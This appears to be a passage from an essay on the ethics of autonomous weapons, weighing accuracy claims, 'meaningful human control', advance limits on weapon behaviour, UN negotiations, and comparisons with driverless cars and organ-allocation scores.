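Schwarz and Renic answer that no critic they know of thinks soldiers are mostly good. They worry that a machine takes over a role that used to require human judgement. A soldier who fires into an area without knowing who is there still understands what it means to kill someone, and can take responsibility for it. They also think Heller compares real soldiers with imaginary machines. He supports his optimism about object recognition with a company's figure of 94.78% accuracy. For his claim about telling real guns from fake ones, he cites a promotional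 video for a scanner meant for shopping malls and hotels.

They are right to be suspicious of such figures. Suppose a system correctly classifies 95% of armed people and 95% of unarmed people, and 20 people in a crowd of 1,000 are armed. It will flag 19 of the armed people and 49 of the 980 unarmed ones, so 72% of the people it flags will be unarmed. Neither side gives figures that would show whether a soldier would do better.

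Better technology could overcome this part of their objection, and recognition software is improving quickly, but the part about human judgement would remain. Schwarz and Renic go further and call autonomous weapons intrinsically evil as instruments of killing, which implies that no level of accuracy would make them acceptable. Heller's challenge has some force here, because if a weapon halved civilian deaths, the civilians it would have saved would have a strong complaint against anyone who refused to use it.

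Keeping a person in charge of each attack may not help much. Schwarz and Renic cite a report about Project Maven, an American system that suggests targets for a human to approve. An operator could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each, hardly enough time to investigate whether the software is right.

### Meaningful human control

Richard Moyes of Article 36, a campaign group, coined the term "meaningful human control" in 2013, when he called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. He wanted humans to control individual attacks, but the group said little about what this required. People now also use the term for cars and medicine (Wood, 2026). In military usage, a human is "in the loop" if she takes part in each decision, "on the loop" if the system acts by itself but she can override it, and "off the loop" if she can do neither once the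 system is running.

The word "meaningful" matters because a person can press a button without understanding what she is approving. The US Department of Defense requires autonomous weapons to be readily understandable to trained operators, give clear feedback on their status, and have clear procedures for switching their functions on and off.

Some accounts of meaningful control would rule out every off-the-loop weapon, and Wood calls them bans in disguise. He argues that a person can control a machine by setting limits before it starts. His example is a smart thermostat that he can adjust only in the morning. It senses how warm he feels and adjusts his office temperature to suit him. When he wears a thick sweater, it cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition may become ill. The thermostat did not respond to the colleague's needs, but Wood thinks it was under his control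 all day and that he was at fault for not thinking of the colleague when he set it.

On this view, an officer who restricts a weapon to certain targets, a certain area and a certain period can control it even if she cannot recall it. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending" because it carries out her decision, and calls a weapon that makes the decision for her "will-offloading".

The distinction is useful, but the thermostat example makes the task look easier than it is. Wood could have foreseen everything that mattered by checking his diary. An officer who releases a weapon for six hours has to foresee who will enter the area during that time, and families may flee through it. Limits set in advance amount to control only if they are tight enough for her to predict roughly what the weapon will do. Wood also assumes that states act in good faith, but a state acting in bad faith could describe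 very loose limits as control.

International negotiators have moved away from the term, probably because some states found it too political. A group of government experts discusses autonomous weapons at the United Nations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's 2025 text refers instead to "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which is compatible with Wood's view. The convention's members asked the group to work out elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding, and to report to their review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block stricter wording.

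### What carries over from cars

Humans are off the loop when a driverless car crashes, but the company still controls the car in the way Wood describes, by limiting the streets, speeds and weather in which it may drive. Weapons can be limited in a similar way, but tests are a less reliable guide to how they will perform in use. A regulator can run a car through 10,000 simulated journeys and expect real traffic to be fairly similar, whereas an enemy will study a weapon and look for situations its makers did not test.

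Publishing the rule is also riskier in war. If everyone knows that a weapon never fires on ambulances, fighters have a reason to travel in them. Deterrence, however, requires publicity, because a secret threat can't prevent anything. There is little reason to keep the rules for allocating donor organs secret, although doctors may learn to influence any input they control. For example, a score that counted time in hospital would give them a reason to admit patients who could stay at home.

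Vehicles, medical systems and weapons all need separate figures for each group they affect. A fleet can reduce average risk and still endanger cyclists, deaths on the waiting list can fall while younger patients wait longer, and an army can save lives overall while killing more civilians. In each case, a technical choice may affect the outcome more than the stated principle does. The constant $\gamma$ in the Munich planner could change whom the taxi hit, and the five-year cap turned a score for benefit into something close to a score for urgency.

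The three kinds of system differ most in what they can do when the software is unsure. A car can brake, which usually reduces harm but may still kill the person in front of it. The liver score offers no such option, because withholding a liver helps no patient. A weapon can hold its fire. Soldiers may die as a result, but holding fire rarely endangers the civilians who have the weakest reason to accept the risk. A rule that requires a weapon to hold fire when in doubt is therefore easier to defend to those civilians than any crash rule is to a pedestrian.
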